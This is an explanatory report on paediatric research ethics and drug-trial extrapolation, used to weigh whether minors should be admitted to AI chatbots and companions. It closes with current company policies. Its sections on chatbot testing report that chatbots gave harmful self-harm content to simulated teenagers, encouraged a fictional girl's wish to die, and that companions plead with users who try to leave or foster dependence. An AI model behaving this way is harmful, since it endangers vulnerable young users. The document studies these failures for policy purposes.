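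The bioethicist David Wendler rejects the risks of daily life as a standard. He argues that people judge everyday dangers badly and mostly ignore them, so their putting up with a risk does not justify imposing it on a child. He would compare research with charitable work, in which children also accept some risk to help strangers. Binik replies that babies do not do charitable work, so the comparison offers no guidance about research on them. She also rejects two other standards. Routine medical examinations are meant to benefit the child, so they are a poor measure for procedures that are not. The risks that parents accept in bringing up their children vary too much between families, and parents do not give babies a moral education either.

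Binik defends the daily life standard on different grounds. Parents who drive a child to the grocery store do not look up accident statistics, and most would still go if they did, because a life without such trips would be worse. On this view, everyday risks are reasonable to accept for the sake of a life worth living, at least among children who are faring well. The argument is more convincing for car rides than for research, because a child benefits from the life that car rides make possible but may get nothing from a blood test done for science. Extending the argument to research requires accepting that helping to produce medical knowledge is also part of a good communal life, and Wendler's charitable standard relies on a similar idea.

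In practice IRBs are often stricter than the wording requires. *Trials and Tribulations of Protecting Children from Environmental Hazards* notes that the ordinary risks of a child's day are typically greater than those that boards allow in research. A literal reading would cause problems with products that children already use. About two-thirds of the Americans aged 9 to 17 in Common Sense Media's survey had used a chatbot, so someone could describe the risks of an untested one as risks of daily life. That argument fails under Binik's version, which requires that a risk be part of a life that is going well, not just that it be common.

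### What adult trials can show about children

The requirement of scientific necessity means that researchers should not run studies in children to establish what studies in adults have already shown. Researchers use extrapolation to work out how much the adult evidence already establishes about children. Regulators from several regions agreed on a common approach to extrapolation through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug rules. The American edition is FDA's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024).

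The method compares a reference population, usually adults, with a target population of children. It asks how similar they are in the disease, in what the body does with the drug and the drug does to the body, and in the response to treatment. Regulators used to treat similarity as a yes-or-no question. E11A treats it as a matter of degree, and ties the amount of new evidence to what remains uncertain:

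- Where the groups are very similar and the evidence is good, exposure matching may be enough. Researchers find the dose that gives children the same concentration of the drug in the blood as the adults it helped, and infer that it will help the children too.
- Where more is uncertain, the company may need a trial that measures whether children get better, up to a full randomised trial.
- In limited circumstances, when there is already robust clinical information, the company may need no new data at all.

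The drug company writes down why it thinks adults and children are similar, lists the gaps in the evidence, and plans studies to fill them. It then checks its assumptions against the results and revises the plan if they were wrong. The two groups may be similar in only some forms of a disease. Most causes of heart failure differ between adults and children, but dilated cardiomyopathy, a weakening and stretching of the heart muscle, is similar in both, so evidence from one group with that condition can be used for the other. The similarity can also fail completely at one age. If a drug acts only on a receptor that babies lack for their first six months, success in adults doesn't predict that it will work in a newborn.

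E11A also warns against pooling adults and children in a way that lets the far more numerous adults determine the result. A company's overall failure rate can hide failures in a small vulnerable group in the same way. E11A also warns against concluding that two groups respond alike because their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose that 50% of adults respond to a drug, with an interval of 47% to 53%, and that 12 of 30 children (40%) do, with an interval of roughly 23% to 59%. The intervals overlap mostly because the trial included so few children, and the children's true rate could be less than half that of adults.

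Safety is harder to extrapolate than benefit, and regulators long considered extrapolating it unacceptable. E11A now permits it to some degree, depending on what is known about the drug. It recommends considering further safety data from children when, for example, a drug belongs to a new class or raises a concern specific to their age. Corticosteroids can slow children's growth, which even a very large trial in adults would not reveal because adults have stopped growing. Some effects on development also take years to appear, so companies may have to keep looking for them after approval.

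Traditionally, companies tested drugs in adults first, then in adolescents, and then in successively younger children. Makers of COVID-19 vaccines followed the same order, though much faster. Each group can provide evidence about the next, and adolescents are a useful intermediate group because their bodies usually handle drugs much as adults' do. But testing one group at a time takes longer. It can also make the later trial harder to run, because once a drug is on the market for adults, doctors prescribe it to children and families have less reason to join a study. RAPS (2024), the news service of a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that information about children is added to a drug's label seven to ten years after the drug is approved for adults.

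E11A therefore strongly recommends including adolescents in adult trials, or studying them in parallel, when the disease, the drug's behaviour and the expected response are similar enough in both groups. The trial may still need different rules for each group, because adults can agree to a placebo or a risk that an IRB would not accept for a 15-year-old, and adolescents need a parent's permission.

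### Therapeutic orphans

The long exclusion of children from drug trials was partly an unintended result of drug safety law. After a drug disaster, a 1962 American law led to labels that reflected what trials had proved. *A New Ethical Challenge for Institutional Review Boards (IRBs)/Ethics Committees (ECs)* (Rose and Kummer, 2015) recounts that manufacturers responded by adding disclaimers that they had not tested the medicine in children. In 1968 the paediatrician Henry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans" because drug development had left them out.

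Children still fell ill, and their doctors prescribed what was available. Prescribing a drug outside the terms of its approval, such as for a different age, dose or illness, is called off-label use. It is legal in the United States and many other countries, and can be good medicine. Much of the improvement in childhood cancer survival came from doctors trying adult drugs in new doses and combinations, usually in organised trials. But doctors who only scale down an adult dose are guessing, because a child's body may work differently. In the 1950s, the antibiotic chloramphenicol killed newborns because their livers could not yet clear it.

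Off-label use remains common. Hoon, Taylor and colleagues (2019) found in *Trends in Off-Label Drug Use in Ambulatory Settings* that American doctors ordered at least one drug off-label in 18.5% of children's outpatient visits between 2006 and 2015. Most drug orders for newborns were off-label. The evidence for such use is often weak. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population* (Petkova, Georgieva and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 2,718 records of off-label uses, only 14% of which were supported by high-quality trials or reviews. Many of the others may be sound treatments, but doctors have no good way to tell which.

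The United States eventually used both incentives and requirements. A 1997 law offered companies six months of extra market protection for studying drugs in children, and the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act continues that offer. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 lets the FDA require studies of new drugs that doctors are likely to prescribe to children. Congress made both arrangements permanent in 2012. The European Union went further in 2007 by requiring companies to agree a paediatric plan with a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) before applying to sell a new drug, even to adults, unless they obtain a waiver. In the following ten years, the EU authorised 273 new medicines and 43 additional dosage forms for children, according to Petkova and colleagues, though this count doesn't show how many would have been authorised without the law.

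HIV treatment shows how delayed testing can harm children. Researchers tested antiretroviral drugs on older adolescents before younger children and on newborns last. Ohene-Kyei, Salzwedel and colleagues (2026), in *HIV Cure Research*, conclude that this stepwise approach held back children's access to newer treatments "by decades". The delay for a single drug could be shorter but still serious. The FDA approved dolutegravir, now a mainstay of treatment, for adults and adolescents aged 12 and over in August 2013, but did not approve it for infants from four weeks old until June 2020. Infants waited longest, even though babies infected at birth can deteriorate quickly without treatment.

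Today 57% of children and adolescents with HIV receive treatment, compared with 77% of adults. A year after starting treatment, 64% of children and 79% of adults have the virus suppressed. Late trials are one reason for this gap. Children also depend on somebody else to have them tested and give them the medicine, and nearly nine in ten of the young people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, where care can be hard to reach. Ohene-Kyei and colleagues would keep the sequence, but they want researchers to set the criteria and dates for including each age group at the outset, so that a younger group does not wait merely because nobody has planned its trial.

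### The complaint that regulators require too many trials

Rose and Kummer make the opposite complaint about Europe. Their main example is melanoma, a skin cancer that is rare in adolescents. In 2008 the EMA decided that there were enough adolescent patients for trials and ended the exemption for melanoma drugs. It relied on American statistics for people aged 15 to 19, although EU law treats 18- and 19-year-olds as adults. More importantly, surgeons cure most young patients by removing the tumour early. Rose and Kummer estimate that only about a tenth of the patients counted were eligible for trials of drugs that act on the whole body, because their cancer had spread. The EMA nevertheless approved at least five plans that required companies to recruit such patients.

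Rose and Kummer call the results "ghost studies", which open at great expense and enrol almost nobody. Their search of an American registry found a trial of ipilimumab, a drug already approved for adults with advanced melanoma. The trial had 32 centres in eight countries and treated 12 adolescents before closing for lack of recruits. In 2017 the FDA approved the drug for patients aged 12 and over, relying mainly on evidence from adults.

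Rose runs a consultancy on paediatric drug development, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, and he chose the article's examples to make a case. The article does not show that most required trials are unnecessary. The melanoma example is still persuasive, because there were too few patients for a separate trial to have given a clear answer. A trial that cannot answer its question also fails the FDA's test of scientific necessity, even when there is a good reason to ask the question.

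Rose and Kummer propose letting adolescents with melanoma join the adult trials. E11A later recommended much the same for diseases that are similar in adolescents and adults. So people who complain of too few trials and people who complain of too many agree that an 18th birthday is a legal boundary, and that researchers who organise their evidence around it can delay a useful trial or run a pointless one.

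### Antidepressants and suicidality

Testing antidepressants in children revealed a harm that results from older adults would not have predicted. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs off-label to depressed adolescents when companies began paediatric trials in the 1990s, many of them to earn the extra market protection. In 2003 a review of the paroxetine trials suggested that the drug increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. That June, British regulators advised doctors not to use it for depression in anyone under 18.

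The FDA wanted to know whether one antidepressant's apparent link to suicidal behaviour in children was real and whether other antidepressants shared it. Companies had recorded similar events in different ways, sometimes listing suicidal behaviour under vague terms such as "emotional lability". The FDA therefore had experts at Columbia University reclassify the events from written descriptions, without knowing which patients had taken the drug. *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, 2006) reports the pooled results of 24 short trials with 4,582 patients. About 4% of patients on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo, a risk ratio of 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

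Only one of the trials showed a statistically significant increase by itself. The average trial had about 190 patients, so if the groups were equal, we would expect roughly four events on the drug and two on the placebo, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A trial needs more than 1,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. The companies had designed their trials to test whether the drugs relieved depression, which requires far fewer patients.

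In October 2004 the FDA ordered manufacturers to add a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidality in children and adolescents. It then turned to adults. In *Risk of Suicidality in Clinical Trials of Antidepressants in Adults*, Stone, Laughren and colleagues (2009) pooled 372 trials with nearly 100,000 participants. Among those with psychiatric conditions, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour on an antidepressant, relative to a placebo, changed steadily with age:

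| Age | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 | 0.97 to 2.71 |
| 25 to 64 | 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.98 |
| 65 and over | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.76 |

For most adults, the drugs seemed to reduce suicidality. Anyone extrapolating from the adult average would have expected them to protect adolescents too. But the youngest adults seemed to respond more like adolescents than like older adults, and in 2007 the FDA extended the warning to people aged 18 to 24. An earlier analysis of the adult trials might have given some notice of the danger, but only if it had separated the youngest participants from the rest.

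The drugs also help some young people. *Clinical Response and Risk for Reported Suicidal Ideation and Suicide Attempts in Pediatric Antidepressant Treatment* (Bridge, Iyengar and colleagues, 2007) pooled 27 trials, including several the FDA had not had. Among depressed patients, 61% improved on an antidepressant and 50% on a placebo. Across all the conditions studied, the drugs raised the rate of suicidal thoughts or attempts by 0.7 percentage points, a smaller increase than the FDA had found. On these figures, if 1,000 depressed patients took the drugs, about 110 would improve who would not have otherwise, and about seven more would have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide.

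A warning that frightened families away from treatment could therefore do harm. *Early Evidence on the Effects of Regulators' Suicidality Warnings* (Gibbons, Brown and colleagues, 2007) found that prescriptions of the main class of antidepressants to young people fell by about 22% in the United States and the Netherlands after regulators issued warnings. Youth suicide rose by 14% in the United States between 2003 and 2004, and by 49% in the Netherlands between 2003 and 2005. The American timing fits poorly with the warnings having caused the rise, because prescriptions fell mainly in 2005, after suicides had risen, and suicides then declined. The Dutch increase involved small numbers, which can change sharply from year to year.

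Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) had better data, from 11 American health plans covering millions of people. In *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage*, they compared outcomes after the warnings with projections from earlier trends. By the second year, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below the trend, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a measure of suicide attempts, were 22% above it. Deaths by suicide did not change. Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014) replied that such poisonings are a poor measure, since they include accidents and miss most other kinds of self-harm, and that other data showed no matching rise in attempts.

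The disagreement has continued. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) defends the warning, arguing that randomised trials are stronger evidence than population-wide trends. *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the more rigorous studies of trends and concluded that the warnings had reduced depression care and increased suicides. Soumerai and Lu worked on both this review and the 2014 study.

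The evidence that antidepressants increase suicidal thoughts and behavior in some young people is stronger than the evidence that the FDA's warning increased suicide, because it comes from randomized trials. But those trials lasted only weeks and recorded no suicides, so they cannot show whether the drugs raise or lower the number of young people who die. The fall in treatment after the warning is well documented, but researchers have not established how it affected deaths. The FDA warned the whole country at once, amid heavy press coverage, so researchers had no comparison group of similar patients whose doctors had not heard the warning.

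## Whether to hold back access until evidence accumulates

A company that does not know how its chatbot treats children can refuse to admit them until it does. The argument for this policy has four premises:

1. Chatbots expose children to harms that adults do not face, or to greater ones.
2. Children cannot consent to those risks for themselves.
3. Evidence from adults does not settle how a model treats children.
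4. Waiting costs children less than the harm it avoids.

Support for holding back access is strongest for companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. In *From bans to recalls*, the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein (2026) proposes that companies should have to prove companions are safe before launch, as drug makers must, and that minors should lose access to existing companions until companies have done so. *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares the present situation to testing unapproved drugs on teenagers. The Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan, quoted in Futurism, says children should not use companions "until there are stronger safeguards". A December 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times calls for a ban on companions for under-18s and limits on other chatbots.

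Some critics would exclude minors from general-purpose chatbots too. An earlier commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) called for a ban on all chatbots for under-18s. Geoffrey Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), written for the Youth AI Safety Institute, argues that ChatGPT should be for adults only until OpenAI can show that its protections work. The line between general-purpose and companion chatbots is also disputed. Bernstein counts ChatGPT among the products with companion features. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that opposes bans, replies in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that ChatGPT was not designed to be a companion.

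### Whether children face greater harm

Bernstein notes that the brain regions that process social reward develop rapidly in adolescence, while the prefrontal cortex, which governs impulse control, matures only in the mid-twenties. A chatbot that always approves should therefore appeal more to a 14-year-old than to an adult, and be harder to put down. Bernstein adds that children learn to handle disagreement and embarrassment by going through them with other children, and that a companion that never disagrees lets them avoid the practice. This harm is particular to childhood and could easily fail to show up in adult data, much as stunted growth could not show up in adult trials of corticosteroids.

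Chatbots have failed simulated teenagers in tests. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, review a test in which researchers posing as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm received harmful content 44% of the time. In another, 30% of the chatbots supported a fictional girl's wish to "join her AI friends in eternity". But these figures have no adult counterpart, so they cannot show that children fare worse than adults. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional harms among both adults and minors, but little scientific evidence about minors. The first premise is plausible for harms to development, but nobody has measured the difference between children and adults for other harms.

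Taken alone, the premise could also justify holding back access for some adults, since an isolated 45-year-old may be at greater risk than a contented 17-year-old. Yet hardly anyone proposes to exclude isolated adults. Defenders of holding back can answer that adults are entitled to take risks that children are not, but that answer depends on the second premise.

### Consent and teenagers' own claims

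Children cannot consent to medical research, so researchers ask a parent for permission and the child for assent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a similar view of chatbots. It argues that a single government rule will suit many families badly because they differ in their values and in the risks they will accept. Bernstein doubts that parental permission offers much protection, because minors routinely get round parental controls and companies have little incentive to enforce them.

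A deeper problem with relying on parents is that they must decide about chatbots without good evidence or any prior review of the risks. In a drug trial, a review board limits the risk before anyone approaches the family. The second premise is therefore mostly an objection to the lack of review. *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Psychotherapy Chatbots in Pediatric Care*, by Herington and the ethicists Bryanna Moore and Şerife Tekin (2025), makes the related point that chatbots used as therapists obscure who is authorising the treatment. In a clinic, a professional and a parent share that decision with the child.

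Teenagers also have claims of their own. *Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives* describes them as neither fully autonomous nor entirely dependent on adults. ITIF points out that many young people ask chatbots about sexuality, health or relationships because they feel unable to ask anyone they know, and that some have parents who do not have their best interests at heart. A rule requiring a parent's permission effectively excludes such teenagers. In *How should we approach chatbots' mental health and privacy concerns?* (Stewart, Saubestre and Gardner, 2026), Sydney Saubestre of New America's Open Technology Institute and Shae Gardner of LGBT Tech likewise want lawmakers to weigh privacy alongside mental health.

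These claims are stronger for information than for companionship. A 16-year-old has a serious interest in learning about contraception in private, but this does not imply an equal interest in using a product designed to plead with her when she tries to log off.

ITIF also argues that legal bans would violate the First Amendment, because they block access to speech for minors and for adults who cannot or will not prove their age. That objection doesn't apply to a company that chooses on its own to admit only adults, since the First Amendment restrains governments. The company would still have to check ages, which reduces everyone's privacy somewhat.

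### What adult evidence leaves open

The third premise has the best support. Zuromski and colleagues found that studies of how chatbots handle suicide risk rely almost entirely on single messages that researchers wrote without young people in mind. Chatbots do well when the risk is obvious and worse when a user hints at it or reveals it gradually, which is how adolescents tend to talk. In one study of indirect prompts, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time. None of the studies examined young people's real conversations with chatbots or followed young users to see whether the conversations changed their suicide risk or willingness to seek help.

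But this premise supports two opposite policies. In medicine, the finding that adult data cannot answer a question is what justifies a trial in children. If nobody runs one, withholding access is less like caution than like the long delay in giving infants newer HIV drugs. Waiting does not by itself produce evidence. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots*, a systematic review, found no study that followed children for more than six months, and attributes this to a small market and weak incentives.

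Exclusion can make research harder. O’Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026), in *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment*, expect Australia's age limit of 16 to hamper studies of 13- to 15-year-olds, because researchers often recruit them through social media. Researchers would have to rely more on gatekeepers such as schools and parents, which could leave out some young people and compromise the privacy of others.

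### What children lose by waiting

The fourth premise depends on how much children gain from chatbots, and the evidence on this is thin too. A speaker at a Brookings (2026) event on chatbots and health welcomed new assistive tools for children with learning differences, but thought that unstructured use of chatbots not designed for children was overshadowing such benefits. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues posed as fictitious teenagers and asked chatbots about eating, weight and appearance. They concluded that chatbots could be a supportive source of information, but also found potentially problematic answers.

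The case for access is strongest for children who have no one else to ask. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, note that more than half of young Americans with mental health needs receive no support, and that cost, waiting lists and stigma keep many away. They report several randomised trials of single-session interventions, which are short structured exercises that a young person completes online. In one trial, users given an exercise were more than twice as likely to use the crisis resources offered as those given only a standard referral. In a large trial of adolescents with symptoms of depression, two such exercises reduced symptoms three months later.

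These trials are good evidence for the exercises, whose content is fixed. They do not test open-ended conversation with a chatbot, and Schleider and Morris do not claim they do. Schleider and Morris want chatbots to direct distressed teenagers to such exercises and to human care, and they warn against "pseudo-therapeutic" conversations. Morris runs Koko, which has paid partnerships with OpenAI and the companion service Character.AI, so he has an interest in chatbots remaining open to teenagers.

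Evidence for the benefits of conversation itself is weaker. Bernstein cites a study of students using Replika, a companion app, in which 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Even 3% would matter greatly if the app had caused the change, but self-reports cannot establish that. She also cites research that found some benefits from moderate chatbot use but linked heavy, long-term use to greater loneliness. Herington and his co-authors doubt that therapy chatbots are "better than nothing" for children, because a poor substitute can set back a child's interests. For instance, a child who feels heard by a chatbot may put off telling an adult. But many children now have effectively no help, and no study has compared their outcomes over time with those of children who use therapy chatbots.

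### Where excluded children go

Holding back access avoids harm only if children stop using the product or turn to something safer. The best available test comes from social media. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and about three months afterwards (*Early days, early insights*, 2026).

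| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Pinterest (not restricted) | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used Reddit (restricted) | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About 13% of all the children had an account before the law and none afterwards. Most of them kept using the restricted platforms without one, and only 3% of all the children gave up both their accounts and the platforms. That is about six of every 100 children who had accounts beforehand.

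Platforms had barely enforced the limit, so it would be wrong to conclude that age limits cannot work. Half of the children who still had accounts said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and only 7% had used a virtual private network to hide their location. Attitudes had changed more than behaviour. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%.

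The evidence of displacement is also tentative. Children used messaging services and online games more often than before, but the survey had no comparison group, and eSafety cannot tell whether the law caused the shifts between platforms. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the survey found "no statistically significant change" in the use of AI chatbots. Children who switch platforms also do not always move to worse ones. *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (AdNews, 2026) cites a commercial survey in which children moved to Discord, but also to YouTube Kids, which is more protected. The fall in parents' awareness is more troubling, because parents who do not know their child is using a product cannot notice that it is doing harm. The fall appeared only among parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12.

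Chatbots may be harder to keep from children than social media. A social network loses much of its appeal when a child's friends leave, but a chatbot stays just as useful. Children can also easily use an adult account instead. Fowler's colleagues sent about 1,000 prompts from adult ChatGPT accounts over a week, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and eventually stating repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to its teenage mode.

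A simple calculation shows when displacement defeats the purpose of exclusion. Suppose that a company could either exclude children or offer them an under-18 mode, and that every child would accept the mode if it were available. Count harm as whatever remains after subtracting the benefits. Exclusion then does less harm only if

share who stop using chatbots > 1 − (harm per child in the under-18 mode ÷ harm per child in what excluded children use instead)

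If the alternative is three times as harmful as the under-18 mode, exclusion is better only if at least two-thirds of the children stop. If only 6% stop, as in Australia, exclusion is better only if the under-18 mode is at least 94% as harmful as the alternative. If the mode is no safer than the alternative, exclusion is better however few children stop. The dispute about waiting therefore depends largely on how much the restricted modes reduce harm.

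Fowler's evidence on that point is discouraging but not decisive. His colleagues ran many of the same tests before and after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. When clinicians thought a prompt warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. But the chatbot refused sexual roleplay and more often urged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. Naming a hotline is also an imperfect measure of safety. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, and none reported calling a crisis line, despite the chatbots' referrals.

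### Where the drug model fails to carry over

Bernstein's proposal assumes that regulators can treat chatbots much as they treat drugs. ITIF rejects a similar comparison with tobacco because tobacco of any brand harms every child who uses it, whereas chatbots differ from one another. That is a fair objection to banning all chatbots, but drugs also differ from one another, and regulators approve them one at a time for that reason. Other differences between drugs and chatbots matter more.

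Exposure matching, as used for drugs, has no equivalent for chatbots, because conversation has no set dose and users decide how much of it to have. Those who become attached will tend to use a chatbot most, so an average over all users is a poor guide to the effects on them. This calls for more caution, although a company can measure exposure precisely and limit it, which a doctor cannot do once a patient has taken a drug home.

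Chatbots also change every few weeks. An antidepressant tested in 2004 is the same molecule today, but a chatbot tested in the spring may run on a different model by the autumn. Each update calls for more caution, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. But frequent updates also weaken the case for a long wait, since a two-year study would evaluate a version no longer in use. Some mistakes are also easier to correct, because a company can change every copy of a chatbot within hours, though it cannot undo harm already done to a child.

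Regulators usually decide whether to approve a new drug before many children have taken it. Most American teenagers already use chatbots, so excluding them now would be a withdrawal, which Bernstein recognises by calling the proposed bans "recalls". Withdrawal can cause harms that refusing entry does not, including the loss of something a child may have come to depend on. This is a reason to rely less on excluding children from existing general-purpose chatbots and to do more to find out what happens when they use them. However, widespread use is not evidence of safety, and this argument does not apply to a new companion chatbot that no child has yet tried.

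In paediatric research, a prospect of direct benefit can justify greater risk. A depressed teenager with no access to care might benefit in this way from a chatbot, but many children who use chatbots have no condition to treat. A healthy child who wants somebody to chat with in the evening has much less to gain, so a risk that would be acceptable in a medicine may be too great in a companion. Present American law is nevertheless less strict with companions, because regulators examine software as a medical device only if its makers intend it for a medical purpose, and a companion sold as entertainment escapes that scrutiny. Bernstein would have regulators look at a product's effects on health rather than its makers' intent.

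A company can change its chatbot for millions of users without an ethics committee's approval. Zuromski and colleagues observe that companies develop their products and then the metrics by which others judge those products. Without outside review, nobody has the job of asking whether a change is worth the risk to children, though this does not in itself make a chatbot dangerous. The natural remedy is to appoint a reviewer, and more caution is appropriate until then.

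### Four policies and the evidence each allows

Companies have more choices than admitting children or keeping them out, and the choices differ in how much anyone can learn from them.

| Policy | What it can show about minors | What stays unknown | Who comes closest to supporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | How the model answers simulated minors; how children fare without the product | How the model treats real children | Bernstein, for companions; Fowler, for ChatGPT until its protections work |
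| Restricted mode | How the model treats minors whose age the company knows or guesses correctly | How it treats minors on adult accounts | OpenAI |
| Invited trial group | Conversations and later outcomes for children of known age, with a comparison group | Rare harms; children whose families would not enrol | Zuromski and colleagues, who call for studies of outcomes |
| Open access with monitoring | Rare harms, across the widest range of users | Which users are minors; what would have happened without the product | ITIF and the Cato Institute, with parents in control |

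Not all child-safety groups favour exclusion. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written before Fowler's tests, his colleagues Torney and Radesky endorsed separate experiences for minors in principle. They asked for evidence that this one worked, including how often it failed to alert parents. CHILD USA, a child-protection group, argues that developers who can foresee misuse have a duty to design against it. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, wants verifiable age checks but says that children "cannot and should not be discouraged" from engaging with AI.

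Excluding children entirely yields little direct evidence about them, though it can yield some about the effects of exclusion. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that uses Australia's age limit as a quasi-experiment, in which the law rather than the researchers changes who has access. The study will follow adolescents' mental health through four rounds of surveys. Such a study might show that children are better off without a product, but it could not show which of the product's behaviours harmed them or whether a better-aligned model would have helped them.

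A restricted mode produces real conversations with children, but the restrictions make those conversations harder to interpret. If a company forbids romantic language and few teenagers become infatuated with its chatbot, the rule may be working, but this is little evidence of how the model would treat a teenager in a situation no rule covers. The sample also overrepresents children who gave their true age, who may be more cautious than those who lied.

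Under open access, a company with millions of users can detect harms too rare to show up in any trial, but it learns about them only after they have happened, and often without knowing that the user was a child. Without a comparison group, it also cannot tell whether the chatbot caused a child's distress or the child turned to it because they were already distressed.

An invited trial is the only one of the four that can both establish who the users are and compare them with similar children without access. A company could recruit children with their assent and a parent's permission, assign access at random, and measure friendships and mood as well as the content of the chats. The trial would be too small to rule out rare harms. If none of 300 children came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Children who volunteer may also have more attentive parents than most.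 By the standards of paediatric research, healthy children should be exposed to little risk, so the trial might start with short, supervised sessions.

Those who would hold back access until companies prove safety need something like this trial to get the proof. Bernstein would require a company to show that its companion stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Simulated users can test the guardrails, but finding out whether a companion displaces children's friends requires observing real children over months. If a ban allows no such trial, no company can meet the requirement, however good its product. It is reasonable to exclude children in general from a new companion while a small invited group tries it. For general-purpose chatbots that most teenagers already use, a restricted mode with a trial alongside it is easier to defend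 than exclusion, provided that independent tests find the mode safer than the adult accounts excluded teenagers would turn to.

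## What companies and laws allow minors to use today

As of December 2026, OpenAI lets teenagers use a restricted mode of ChatGPT, Anthropic limits its own Claude app to adults, and Google is opening Gemini even to children under 13 if their parents turn it on. All three companies decide by age, and none of their published rules require a model to achieve a specific test result before an age group may use it.

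| Product | Minors admitted | Main conditions | Evidence needed before admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ages 13 to 17 | Restricted mode for users who say they are under 18 or appear to be | No published threshold |
| Claude app | None | Users must be 18; app stores report ages in some US states | No published threshold |
| Other organisations' products built on Claude | Whatever ages the organisation serves | Safeguards, legal compliance, and telling users that they are talking to an AI | No published threshold, though Anthropic audits organisations later |
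| Gemini | Teenagers, and under-13s whose parents turn it on | Under-13s in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have no access | No threshold in the 2023 announcement for teenagers |

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the restricted mode on 18 August. ChatGPT automatically applies it to users who give an age from 13 to 17 and to users whom OpenAI's age prediction classifier estimates to be under 18, based on account and usage signals. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), users whose age is uncertain get the teenage version by default, and adults can verify their age to leave it. Age prediction makes mistakes, so the mode will include some adults and miss some teenagers.

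The mode's behaviour rules come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how it wants its models to behave. In December 2025 the company added principles for users under 18. Under these principles, the model should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, and treat teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults. It should also take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The 2026 version adds that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

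OpenAI describes the principles as intended behaviour, so testers can use them as a standard, but they are not evidence that the model meets it. The company has begun publishing some evidence in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The tests it lists for under-18s cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, but not emotional dependence, which the principles forbid the model to encourage.

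Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, manage some other settings, and choose times when Study Mode is on by default. Study Mode guides a student through a problem instead of just answering it. OpenAI also alerts these parents in a limited set of high-risk situations, which now includes eating disorders. The alerts include only limited information about the conversation. A teenager without a linked parent still gets the default protections, including reminders to take breaks, but no parent gets an alert.

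Teenagers were using ChatGPT before most of these protections existed. OpenAI introduced parental controls, the under-18 principles and age prediction one after another, then combined them in the new mode. OpenAI does not mention in the announcement any finding that would have kept teenagers out, so this was not staged deployment as defined earlier. But the mode gives OpenAI a large set of conversations, mostly with minors, that it can study separately.

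### Claude and the products built on it

Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* says that everyone with a Claude account must be at least 18. New laws in some American states require app stores to verify users' ages and share them with developers. Anthropic uses this information to block people whom Apple's or Google's store identifies as minors, and is extending the check state by state. The check does not cover minors who open Claude in a web browser.

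Minors can still talk to the same models through other organisations' products. A tutoring company's app, for example, can send requests to Claude through Anthropic's application programming interface (API). Anthropic requires such organisations to follow child-safety and privacy laws and to tell users they are talking to an AI. It also expects them to add safeguards suited to their product, such as age verification, content filters and monitoring. Anthropic may supply a child-safety system prompt (standing instructions for the model), but warns that such measures can fail.

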